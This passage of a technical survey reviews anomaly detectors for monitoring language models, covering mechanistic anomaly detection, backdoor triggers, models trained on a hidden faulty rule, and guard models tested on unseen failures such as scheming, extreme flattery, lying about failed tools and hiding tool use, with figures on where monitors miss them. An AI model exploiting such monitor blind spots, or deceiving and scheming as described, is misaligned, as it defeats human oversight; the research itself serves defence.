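The first three sources contain offensive posts and comments, while the safe prompts are instructions to an assistant, so a detector that only distinguished comments from instructions would do well on them. The last four sources contain harmful requests to an assistant, which are closer to what a deployed model receives, and T3 did well on only one of these four.

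T3's results also depend on the embedding, and a larger embedding model evidently doesn't necessarily produce a better detector. With an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, the same version of T3 missed 40% of the OffensEval posts.

### Flagging unusual reasons

A text detector can't help when both the request and the reply look ordinary but the model has produced the reply in an unusual way. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Paul Christiano, Alignment Research Center, 2022) illustrates this problem with a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In the training data, whenever the predicted images show a diamond, the real diamond is still in the vault. In a later input, a robber replaces the diamond with a perfect fake between two frames of video. The model predicts the same images as before, but for a different reason.

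Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag such cases by looking at how the model arrives at its output. Let f(x) measure the behaviour of interest, such as how strongly the model predicts that a diamond will appear, and let E[f] be its average on normal data. For a new input x*, the method tries to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the usual reasons can explain. ARC stresses that this differs from checking whether x* looks unusual, since a model may handle an odd input in the normal way or an ordinary input in an abnormal way.

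Backdoors provide a clean test of a monitor. An attacker trains a model to behave normally unless the input contains a secret trigger, and the monitor has to recognise inputs that activate the backdoor. The trigger could be an innocent phrase with nothing unusual for an input detector to flag. ARC also proposes more natural tests. For example, a character in a story may give a wrong answer because the model lacks the fact or is portraying someone who would lie. The text could be identical in both cases.

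ARC planned to find an explanation of the model's normal behaviour and then check whether it still holds for each new input. In 2022 ARC had no adequate definition of such an explanation, and it thought there was a good chance that finding such explanations would be impossible. Fitting a novelty detector to activations is a much easier substitute. The detector checks whether the activations look unusual, which may happen for harmless reasons, and it can miss an abnormal mechanism that doesn't affect the activations at the layer and token it reads.

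### Clusters of sparse features

Chen and colleagues developed activation detectors that learn from safe data alone. Their normal baseline for each model has about 206,000 examples. Most of the sources are collections of maths problems, code and general instructions. The rest are harmless examples from two safety benchmarks, BeaverTails and ToxiGen, and the model's correct refusals of attacks from a third, HarmBench.

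The first step is to rewrite the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns each vector into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. This autoencoder has 16,384 features, and about 100 are active for a typical input to some of the models. It learns to reproduce activations from the safe data, with a penalty for every active feature.

The second stage groups the safe examples with k-means, using between 50 and 200 clusters. A cluster might hold, say, arithmetic answers or refusals. The third stage applies a mask that keeps only the features most often active on safe data. For LLaMA3-8B it keeps 400 of the 16,384. The final stage finds the cluster whose centre is nearest to the new item and adds up the differences from that centre:

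score = Σⱼ |zⱼ − μⱼ|

where j runs over the features in the mask, zⱼ is the item's value for feature j, and μⱼ is the value at the centre.

Suppose a cluster of cooking advice has average values of 3, 2 and 1 for three features in the mask. A reply with values of 2.5, 2 and 0 gets a score of 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5. If the reply also strongly activates a feature that safe data almost never activate, the score stays at 1.5 because the mask excludes that feature.

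Chen and colleagues also built a more elaborate version that learns a separate mask for each cluster and, for some models, slightly adjusts the autoencoder within each cluster. Its score is the error in reconstructing the original activations.

On LLaMA3-8B, the simple version had an AUROC of 0.937, averaged over harmful material from BeaverTails, ToxiGen and HarmBench. A Mahalanobis distance on the original activations reached 0.913, and a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples, reached 0.972. The gap to the probe looks small until one fixes the false-alarm rate. The table shows average detection rates at 5%:

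| Model | Simple version | Elaborate version | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 46% | 45% | 41% | 38% | 91% |
| Ministral-8B | 68% | 69% | 46% | 66% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 58% | 46% | 64% | 96% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 54% | 72% | 42% | 73% | 95% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 26% | 64% | 64% | 62% | 94% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 29% | 36% | 26% | 34% | 88% |

The probe was tested on the same kinds of harm it was trained on, so its lead might shrink on new kinds. Even so, the detectors trained on safe data missed more than a quarter of the harmful material on every model.

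Among the detectors trained on safe data, none was consistently the best, and sparse features helped only slightly. Across the five larger models, the average AUROC was 0.904 for the simple version of the sparse-feature detector, 0.909 for the elaborate version and 0.903 for the Gaussian mixture, which used the original activations. Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by AUROC, so labelled harmful examples influenced the comparison.

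They argue that detection works because activations vary in far fewer ways than their number of dimensions suggests. On LLaMA3-8B, 72 directions account for 90% of the variation in the sparse features across all safe data. Within a typical cluster, 22 directions are enough when using the features most common there. A detector therefore needs much less data than 16,384 features would seem to require. However, choosing the most frequent features separately for each cluster lowered the average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790. The single mask raised the AUROC by 0.12 on GPT-oss-20B and by 0.09 on Gemma-4-26B, but made no difference on LLaMA3-8B.

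Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) argue in *Watch the Weights* that activation-based methods have a more basic limitation, because they usually assume that the available data resemble the data that will reveal the problem. A backdoor's trigger is by definition missing from ordinary data, so a method that studies activations on those data may never encounter the behaviour it triggers. Zhong and Raghunathan instead compare a fine-tuned model's weights with the original's, then watch activations along the directions in which the weights changed most.

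A novelty detector doesn't need examples of the trigger, but it still has part of this problem. A sparse autoencoder trained on safe data is unlikely to learn a feature for something absent from that data. Even if it does, a mask that keeps frequent features may discard it. A Mahalanobis distance on the original activations is less affected, because it increases sharply when activations move in a direction where normal data hardly vary.

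### Unusual requests and harmful requests

Every detector in this section assumes that harmful items look unusual, but this assumption can fail. A detector may flag a harmless question about how to store potatoes over the winter because it is written in a dialect that the normal baseline barely contains, yet miss a request in plain standard English for how to read a partner's private messages without being noticed.

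An input detector is likely to flag the potato question, unless the embedding model has learned to ignore dialect. It could easily pass the other request, since many harmless questions about phones and messages use almost the same words. An activation detector is somewhat more likely to classify both correctly. If the model understands the dialect and gives ordinary advice in standard English, the activations at the end of its reply may look normal. If the model explains how to spy on the partner, the activations may differ from those of harmless technical help, but only if the model represents the harmful purpose at that point. If the model refuses to help with the spying, the activations should resemble those of refusals in the baseline. An operator looking for harmful replies would then rightly get no alarm, but an operator looking for malicious users would miss this user.

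Neither study tested dialects, but both contain evidence on harmful requests in ordinary words. When Ganguly and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to prompt embeddings, its AUROC was between 0.22 and 0.27 on AdvBench, BeaverTails, MaliciousInstruct and XSTest. This means a harmful prompt looked more normal than a safe one about three times in four. T3 did much better on AdvBench but was only modestly better than chance on BeaverTails. Another test used a collection of conversations, treating the replies people had preferred as normal and the replies they had rejected as anomalies. The two replies in a pair often differed by only a few words, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, and no method did significantly better than chance.

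Ganguly and colleagues find T3's result on HILL more encouraging. HILL is a jailbreak that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions, and T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 on 46 such prompts. They suggest that harmful intent leaves atypical patterns even in innocent-looking questions. But all 46 prompts came from one method of disguise, and T3's recall and coverage features respond to groups of similar prompts, so T3 may have detected the disguise. Showing that it detected the harm would require testing it on harmless student questions in the same style.

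Most of the benchmarks have this weakness. Separating novelty from harm requires four groups of requests: familiar and harmless, unfamiliar and harmless, familiar and harmful, and unfamiliar and harmful. A test that uses only the first and last can't show whether a detector responds to harm or to unfamiliar topics or styles. In the multilingual tests of T3, for instance, the anomalies were harmful prompts in up to 14 languages, while the safe prompts came from the same collection as the normal baseline. The high AUROCs therefore don't show how T3 would treat a harmless request in an unfamiliar language. In one test, Ganguly and colleagues counted every prompt labelled adversarial as a target, including those labelled harmless.

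Ganguly and colleagues' most informative test for this purpose is OR-Bench, because its safe prompts also touch on sensitive subjects. They trained T3 on 3,500 of these safe prompts and tested it on others and on 600 toxic prompts from the same benchmark. Its AUROC was 0.93, and it missed 25% of the toxic prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate. Including the right kind of difficult but harmless requests in the baseline evidently helps. They also tried to make harmful intent easier to detect by adding a language model's written safety analysis to each prompt before embedding it, but this lowered the AUROC to 0.86.

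The first experiment by Chen and colleagues separates topic from harm somewhat better, because their baseline includes harmless examples from the benchmarks that supply the harmful ones. They then added the missing group of unfamiliar but harmless material, taken from a test of common-sense sentence completion and a collection of helpful conversations. They kept the threshold that gave 5% false alarms on familiar safe data. On the new material, the simple version's false-alarm rates were:

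| Model | False alarms on harmless new material |
|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 12% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 16% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62% |
| Ministral-8B | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 92% |

With this material among the safe items, the AUROC was below 0.5 on three of the six models. The detection rate also varied greatly with the mix of harms. When Chen and colleagues pooled all the harmful material instead of averaging the three categories, the simple version caught 14% of it on LLaMA3-8B and less than 1% on three other models. This was presumably because it detected the most common kind of harm poorly.

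False alarms are also spread unevenly among familiar requests. On LLaMA3-8B, 98 clusters had at least ten safe items. The 5% threshold flagged no safe items in 71 of these clusters, but it flagged more than half of the safe items in seven others. If requests from users of the rare dialect mostly fell into one of those seven clusters, the detector would flag most of their harmless requests even though its overall false-alarm rate stayed at 5%.

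The clusters also offer a partial remedy. Most of the harmful items fell in a few clusters, and most of the harmless new ones fell in a few others, so Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of each group. False alarms on the remaining harmless new items fell to at most 4.1%, and the AUROC rose to at least 0.96 on every model.

This required about 3,100 labelled harmful examples per model, so the improved results are not evidence about detectors trained only on normal data. The labelled harmless examples also came from the same two sources as the test items, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a third source. Chen and colleagues warn that an operator who faces many false alarms on new but harmless requests may loosen the threshold and so miss more real harm. They advise against replacing supervised safety systems with such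 detectors.

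## Has combining detectors improved the monitoring of neural networks?

To monitor a neural network with more than one detector, an engineer can fit a novelty detector to every layer, compute several kinds of novelty score from the same layer, or add a novelty detector to a classifier that detects known failures. Researchers have tried all three, at first mainly on networks that classify text or images and later on language models.

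### Every layer of a text classifier

Detectors for text classifiers traditionally used only the last layer. In *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2023) found that the last layer was rarely the best for recognising unfamiliar text, and that the best layer varied with the kind of text. An engineer with no examples of the unfamiliar text can't tell which layer to choose, so the researchers combined the scores from all the layers.

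They used BERT and similar networks, which read text but don't write it, and trained each to sort one dataset into between 2 and 150 classes. The anomalies were texts from other datasets. Their method has three steps:

1. Score the text at every layer against each class of training texts. In a network with 12 layers, this gives 12 scores per class.
2. For each class, fit a second novelty detector to the lists of scores that its training texts receive, and use it to score the new text's list.
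3. Take the lowest result over all classes, since a normal text needs to resemble only one class.

The layer scores were the Mahalanobis distance, the cosine similarity to the closest training text, and a "depth" score that measures how near the edge of the training data a text lies in many random directions. Depth could also serve as the second detector, as could an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate an item from the rest. Anomalies usually need fewer. The table gives average AUROCs, with the false-alarm rate at 95% detection in brackets:

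| Score at each layer | Last layer only | Plain mean of layers | Isolation forest | Depth as second detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.92 (25%) | 0.74 (59%) | 0.94 (19%) | 0.81 (44%) |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 (22%) | 0.93 (25%) | 0.94 (12%) | 0.99 (2%) |
| Depth | 0.66 (79%) | 0.84 (47%) | 0.89 (34%) | 0.82 (43%) |

Cosine similarity combined by depth even beat an "oracle" that always used the best single layer, so the layers must contain complementary information. But averaging the Mahalanobis distances more than doubled the false-alarm rate, perhaps because layers with larger distances dominated the mean. Depth, the best second detector for cosine similarity, also made the Mahalanobis results worse. Only tests on labelled anomalies revealed which pairing was best. Without labels, the isolation forest would have been a safer choice because it improved all three scores.

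The 2% false-alarm rate is an average over more than 180 pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so the rate must have been close to zero for most pairs and very high for a few. Telling apart texts from different datasets is also easier than most monitoring, since the datasets often differ in topic and style. Darrin and colleagues fitted the second detector to scores of the same texts that the first detectors learned from, so an alarm threshold set on those scores would probably be too low.

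### Several scores for one image

Novello and colleagues combined different scoring methods for image classifiers. Besides the majority vote described earlier, they tried three rules that learn from normal images how the scores vary together. The simplest calculates the share of calibration images whose scores are all at or below those of the new image:

F(s₁, s₂) = share of calibration images with first score ≤ s₁ and second score ≤ s₂

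It raises an alarm when F is high. This resembles an AND rule, because F can't exceed the share for either score alone. If an image has a higher first score than 99.9% of normal images but an average second score, F is at most about 0.5 and the rule raises no alarm. Another rule estimates the same quantity with a copula, a formula for the dependence between several variables. The last rule extends ranks to several dimensions by matching the calibration scores to points on nested spheres.

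They tried each rule with three ways of choosing which of 28 scoring methods to combine, giving 12 results for each test. "Near" anomalies resemble the normal images, and "far" ones look very different. The figures are AUROCs:

| Normal images | Anomalies | Best single method | Range of the 12 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.907 | 0.902–0.911 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.933 | 0.956–0.968 |
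| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.804 | 0.803–0.822 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.866 | 0.880–0.907 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.838 | 0.838–0.883 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.930 | 0.942–0.958 |

Of the 72 results, 60 were better than the best single method and five were worse, by at most half a percentage point. Combining more than four methods brought little or no further gain. The choice of methods mattered more than the fusion rule, and the best set was different in each of the six tests. Novello and colleagues chose each set using half of the anomalous images and tested it on the other half, so these gains depend on having labelled examples of the anomalies to be detected. In a more realistic experiment, they chose the methods using other unfamiliar images instead. Many of the resulting combinations still balanced near and far detection better than any single method.

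Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, avoid this search by designing one extra signal to add to any existing detector. They aim it at near anomalies, such as a kind of animal that the classifier never learned but that looks like one it knows. A sparse autoencoder first learns 6,144 features from normal images. For each of the classifier's 1,000 classes, the method keeps the directions of the 16 features most active on that class. When a new image arrives, it measures the Mahalanobis distance from the average of the predicted class, using only those 16 directions. It then standardises both scores on normal images and adds them:

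combined score = z₁ + 0.5 z₂

where z₁ comes from the existing detector and z₂ from the new signal. The weight of 0.5 was the same in every test, and Shin and Kim chose it in advance because they trusted the established detector more.

They added the signal to 18 detectors on seven image classifiers, and the AUROC for near anomalies rose in all 126 cases. The gains were much larger for weak detectors than for strong ones, as these AUROCs for one of the classifiers show:

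| Existing detector | Near, alone | Near, with signal | Far, alone | Far, with signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size (GradNorm) | 0.393 | 0.594 | 0.418 | 0.650 |
| Energy | 0.624 | 0.733 | 0.790 | 0.859 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.739 | 0.786 | 0.907 | 0.917 |
| Mahalanobis variant (MDS++) | 0.799 | 0.811 | 0.933 | 0.923 |

The strongest detector in the table became slightly worse at finding far anomalies. Such losses occurred in 57 of 378 tests and never exceeded about 1.8 percentage points. Many involved close-up photographs of textures, which the new signal detects poorly on its own. A smaller weight of 0.25 would have kept most of the gain on near anomalies with a smaller loss on far ones.

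Shin and Kim tested whether any second detector would have helped as much by replacing their signal with each of six established detectors at the same weight. On a ResNet-50 classifier, the established detectors raised the near AUROC by 1.9 points on average, while the new signal raised it by 4.8. The new signal also improved each of 714 existing two-detector combinations. This is good evidence that it adds information, though on one classifier a strong established detector was an equal or better partner for almost half of the detectors.

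The practical gain was still modest. On the three main classifiers, the best combination had to flag 61% of normal images to catch 95% of near anomalies, which is more false alarms than any service could review.

### Language models with a hidden faulty rule

These image and text experiments test whether a detector flags unfamiliar inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) studies a problem closer to ARC's, in which a model handles similar questions in two different ways. Johnston and Belrose work at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group.

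They trained two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions that named a character. The training answer was correct when the character was Alice, but when it was Bob, the answer followed a faulty rule that often gave the right answer. Ignoring the carried digit when adding would be one such rule. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, hemispheres, science, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another.

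With only two names, a detector could succeed by noticing that a prompt didn't contain "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character. They fitted the detectors to the easiest quarter of questions with four of the Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter with twelve other names of each kind. The extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task but one.

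The normal test questions therefore also differed from the detector's baseline, because they were harder and used new names. The detector had to flag the change from correct answering to the faulty rule without flagging those differences. This is a fairer test than most, because harmless requests to a deployed model also vary in difficulty and wording.

The detectors worked on the model's activations and on the effects of its attention heads, which move information between tokens. To measure a head's effect, the researchers estimated how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if they replaced the head's output, for instance with its average. Effects come closer to ARC's aim than activations do, because they show which parts of the model influenced the answer.

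The Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The local outlier factor did slightly better, with 0.846 and 0.762. Performance varied widely between tasks. It was often near perfect on arithmetic but close to chance on several other tasks. A probe trained on labelled examples of common misconceptions reached only 0.642 on Mistral, so labels for a different kind of error helped little.

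The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer as on those where they would differ. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 when the answers matched and 0.790 when they differed, so it was evidently not detecting wrong answers. It may have been detecting the model's use of the faulty rule, which was the aim, or merely that the name was Bob-like.

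### What combining layers achieved

On Mistral, combining the local outlier factors from all layers raised the AUROC from 0.855 for the average layer to 0.999 on addition, and from 0.732 to 0.846 on hemispheres. Averaging the results that Johnston and colleagues give for each task shows how general this was:

| Model and detector | Average layer | All layers combined | Best fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|
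| Mistral, local outlier factor on activations | 0.749 | 0.846 | none better |
| Mistral, local outlier factor on effects | 0.775 | 0.850 | none better |
| Mistral, Mahalanobis on effects | 0.719 | 0.827 | none better |
| Llama, Mahalanobis on activations | 0.706 | 0.741 | 0.769 |
| Llama, local outlier factor on effects | 0.712 | 0.730 | 0.741 |
| Llama, Mahalanobis on effects | 0.634 | 0.639 | 0.712 |

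Combining layers did better than the average single layer every time. For the three Mistral detectors, the combination did better overall than any single layer. On Llama, one well-chosen layer did better than the combination, but finding it required labelled anomalies. The last column uses the same layer for every task, so a different layer may have done better on some tasks.

Combining layers made detection worse on a few tasks. When the Mahalanobis distance used Llama's effects on sentiment questions, the average layer had an AUROC of 0.441, meaning it tended to rate normal questions as more anomalous than anomalous ones. Combining the layers reduced the AUROC to 0.322, because averaging strengthens whatever most layers have in common, including errors.

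The table omits the local outlier factor on Llama's activations because its results can't show the effect of combining. On each task, the average layer, the best option and the combination all have the same figure, such as 0.583 on hemispheres. Llama also never learned to answer hemisphere questions differently for the two characters, so there was no faulty rule to detect.

This second problem also affects the comparison between the models. Llama's overall average of 0.741 includes hemispheres and two other tasks on which the model hadn't learned the difference. Without these three, the Mahalanobis distance averages 0.857 with all layers combined and 0.860 at the best fixed layer. The three tasks therefore account for much of Llama's apparent weakness and most of that single layer's advantage over all layers combined.

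Llama's results remain uneven on the tasks it did learn. The same detector had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on all five kinds of arithmetic, but only 0.49 on populations and 0.54 on sentiment. For populations, nearly all the easy Alice questions had the correct answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones had "false", so a detector may have reacted to the answer. Johnston and colleagues found that detection was generally worse when changing the name had less effect on the model's answers, except on sentiment. They suggest testing whether models trained on more text are harder to monitor this way, since two models are too few to tell.

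### Do different detectors make different mistakes?

Johnston and colleagues also joined the activations and the effects into one list and fitted a detector to it. They report no improvement but give no figures. Each layer has thousands of activations but only a few dozen attention heads, so the effects may have had little influence on the result. Standardising the two detectors' scores and adding them would give both equal weight, but they don't report trying this.

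They then compared the Mahalanobis distance on activations with three other detectors. Each comparison used the AUROCs that two detectors achieved on many pairings of task and layer:

| Compared with | Correlation of AUROCs |
|---|---|
| Local outlier factor on activations | 0.97 |
| Number of sparse features never active on trusted data | 0.99 |
| Local outlier factor on effects | 0.60 |

They take the first two results to suggest that most detectors using activations draw the same distinctions. The correlations show only that the detectors succeed on the same tasks and at the same layers, but the benefit of combining them depends on whether they misjudge the same items.

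For example, suppose two detectors both have an AUROC of 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.5 on hard ones. Their AUROCs have a correlation of 1 across tasks. If their scores also match on every question, combining them leaves the AUROC on easy tasks at 0.9. If their errors are instead independent and their scores follow bell curves of equal width, adding the scores raises that AUROC to about 0.965. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the detectors' scores on individual questions.

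The correlation of 0.60 shows that detectors run on activations and detectors run on effects succeed on different tasks. On Mistral, when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on effects. On the populations task, it did better on activations (0.987) than on effects (0.909). An engineer who doesn't know which kind of failure to expect has a good reason to run both detectors, even though the simplest way of combining them didn't help.

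### Scoring a whole batch

The results so far come from detectors that use only trusted questions before scoring a new one. Johnston and colleagues also tested detectors that could use the whole batch of unlabelled test questions before scoring any of them. The most successful used a "quantum entropy" score, which rescales the activations so that trusted data vary equally in every direction, then finds directions in which the batch varies more. If many questions trigger the faulty rule, they may form a group that increases the batch's variation in one direction. The score combines the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with the distance along that direction.

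With all layers combined, this detector had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, the best results in the study. Individual layers averaged only 0.806 on Mistral. On Mistral's sentiment questions, combining layers raised the AUROC from 0.746 to 0.975. Access to the batch was not enough by itself to match these results. Another method, which compared a Gaussian fitted to the trusted data with one fitted to the batch, averaged 0.828 on Mistral.

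Anomalies were common in these batches. As with T3's batch features, the advantage would probably disappear in a service where only 10 requests in a million are anomalous. The method may be more useful for reviewing a suspicious set of requests after the fact.

### Adding novelty detectors to a trained guard model

Many services use a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled conversations to recognise unsafe ones. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novelty detectors could help a guard model catch kinds of failure missing from its training data.

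Existing guard models have seen so many kinds of failure that a researcher can't easily find a new one. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. A language model checked samples of these conversations for the excluded failures and usually flagged less than 1%, mostly by mistake. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, then measured how many of the new failures it caught.

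This is the only study in this section that reports detection at a low, fixed false-alarm rate. Darrin and colleagues, and Shin and Kim, instead fix the detection rate at 95% and report the false-alarm rate, which can be very high. Novello and colleagues, and Johnston and colleagues, report only AUROCs for their combinations.

One novelty detector measured perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations finds the words hard to predict. The other measured the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's own activations at the last token. The monitor added the novelty score to the guard model's score:

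combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score

The researchers took a weighted average of the two detectors' normalised scores, choosing the largest weight λ that didn't reduce the detection of familiar unsafe conversations. Both the guard model and the weight relied on labelled failures, although not on the seven new kinds. The results show what novelty detectors add to a trained classifier, but not how well they would work alone.

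For a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the detection rates at 1% false alarms were:

| New kind of failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
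| Pretending that a failed or missing tool worked | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The novelty detectors helped substantially with the first four kinds of failure, but every monitor in the table missed more than 90% of failures of the last three kinds. When a model lies about a tool, only a few words may be unusual, and averaging perplexity over the whole conversation hides them. For these failures, adding perplexity to the Mahalanobis detector lowered the detection rate. The monitor gave the two scores equal weight, although they were evidently not equally informative.

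The benefit of a second novelty detector varied between models as well. These are the detection rates at 1% false alarms, averaged over the seven new kinds of failure:

| Model behind the monitor | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.0% | 25.1% | 27.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.2% | 35.9% | 33.3% |
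| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 24.7% | 27.0% | 29.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 27.9% | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 34.6% | 37.1% | 37.0% |

Adding at least one novelty detector improved the average on all six models. With both detectors, the smallest Qwen monitor slightly outperformed a guard model 20 times its size. But using both scored only about three percentage points higher than the better detector alone on that Qwen model, and at most about one point higher on any other. On Gemma 2 27B, using both was 2.6 points worse than using the Mahalanobis distance alone.

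Combining five guard models, by contrast, reduced the average on Gemma 2 9B from 31.3% to 29.5%. Their outputs were highly correlated, so the extra copies added little information. The ensemble also used the highest of the five scores, so any one model could cause a false alarm.

For other thresholds, Feng and colleagues give only an average that counts familiar unsafe conversations as an eighth category with the seven new kinds of failure. On this measure, the novelty detectors helped less at a stricter threshold. At 0.5% false alarms, the Gemma 2 9B guard model averaged 33.7% alone and between 34.9% and 36.0% with one or both detectors. At 2%, it averaged 44.1% alone and between 48.2% and 56.3% with them. Small differences mean little, because about 11 of the 2,160 safe test conversations determine the 0.5% threshold, and two sets of published results for 1% differ by up to 1.7 points.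 Even so, the trend is discouraging for a busy service, which needs a false-alarm rate far below 0.5%.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether training guard models on more kinds of failure could make novelty detection unnecessary. They trained a guard model on six of the seven new kinds and tested it on the remaining one. They compared this with seven guard models, each trained on one of the new kinds, and counted a failure as caught if any model trained on a different kind caught it. Training on six kinds together was clearly better for scheming and hidden tool use, but made little difference for most of the others. More varied labels may therefore help guard models catch some unforeseen failures, but not reliably.

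Adding novelty detectors also caused many false alarms on safe Swahili conversations, despite the 1% threshold. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model on its own flagged none of them. With perplexity it flagged 10.9%, with the Mahalanobis distance 98.4%, and with both 97.8%. Because the scores were added together, one extremely high distance could cause an alarm even when perplexity was unremarkable. An AND rule that required alarms from both the perplexity and the Mahalanobis monitors could have flagged at most 10.9% of the Swahili conversations, but it would also have caught fewer failures. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's baseline reduced its false alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6% and left the average detection rate unchanged.

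## What counts as a false alarm in a running system?

A false-alarm rate is a share of the units counted, and experiments so far have used different units: images, prompts, questions and whole conversations. An operator also has to choose an alarm unit, the thing for which one false alarm is counted. Suppose a monitor checks every message to an assistant, and a reviewer who receives an alarm reads the whole conversation. The reviewer reads the same amount whether one message triggered the false alarm or three did, so the alarm unit is the conversation. For an agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, the unit might be the task. If an alarm can suspend an account, the unit should probably be the user.

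### How repeated checks add up

Suppose a monitor checks a safe unit n times, each check has a false-alarm rate p, and the errors are independent. The monitor stays silent only if all n checks do, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses this formula to show that ten checks at 5% each raise a false alarm in 40.1% of safe tasks. Much lower rates add up too:

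| Checks per unit | 5% per check | 0.1% per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 92.3% | 4.9% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 39.4% |

Messages in one conversation are rarely independent, since a user who writes in a rare dialect may look unusual in every message. Without independence, the false alarm rate per unit can be anywhere from p to np (or 100%, if np is larger). It equals p if all the checks raise their false alarms in the same units, and np if no two checks ever do. Ten checks at 5% could therefore flag anywhere from 5% to 50% of safe tasks, and testing more individual messages would not narrow that range. An engineer who knew only the rate per message and wanted to flag at most 0.1% of 50-message conversations would have to keep that rate at or below 0.002%.

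Measuring the rate per unit directly is better. A unit has at least one alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the engineer can record the highest score in each normal conversation and set the threshold from those scores. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a monitor on whole outputs this way and counts any alarm during a safe output as a false alarm. It compares this monitor with *E-valuator* (2025), which accumulates evidence in a statistical test that remains valid even if checked at every step. The single threshold performed about as well and raised alarms earlier, typically about halfway through an incorrect solution to a maths problem. Both methods used scores from models trained mainly on labelled examples.

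Averaging over the unit is riskier. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) averaged the embeddings of all the steps in an agent's task and applied standard novelty detectors to the average. The detectors performed poorly because the ordinary steps diluted the anomalous ones.

Taking the highest score in a conversation makes long conversations more likely to be flagged, because they have more chances to produce a high score. A threshold that flags 1% of all conversations may flag hardly any short ones and a large share of the longest.

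### How many normal units a threshold needs

An engineer may want to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below some limit α. The simplest approach is to score n independent normal units and place the threshold at the highest of their scores. Let t be the score that a share α of all normal units exceed. The actual false-alarm rate is above α only if the threshold is below t, which happens only if all n units score below t. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the probability that they all do is (1 − α)ⁿ. The engineer therefore needs

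(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

| Limit on the false-alarm rate | Normal units needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The minimum number of units is about 3/α. Nuclear engineers know this result as Wilks' formula, and *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017) applies it to small samples of radioactive waste. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) derives the same minimum for classifiers that may decline to decide. A 0.1% limit requires 2,995 units, about three times the 999 needed for a conformal p-value of 0.001, but the conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

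The units must be independent, so 59 messages from one conversation count as one unit. The units must also come from the same distribution as later traffic.

The minimum number of units rarely gives a good threshold. With 59 units and a 5% limit, the false-alarm rate would average 1/60, or 1.7%, so the detector would miss anomalies that a less cautious threshold would catch. The threshold would also depend heavily on which 59 units the engineer collected. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) simulated 1,000 samples of 59 values and found that their maximum varied widely. With 93 units, the engineer can use the second-highest score. With 372, the engineer can use the twelfth-highest, which raises the average false-alarm rate to 3.2%.

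None of these numbers guarantees that a detector will catch any anomalies. A detector that scored every conversation at random could be certified with the same 2,995 units, but it would catch at most about 0.1% of anomalies.

### Good ranking, few detections

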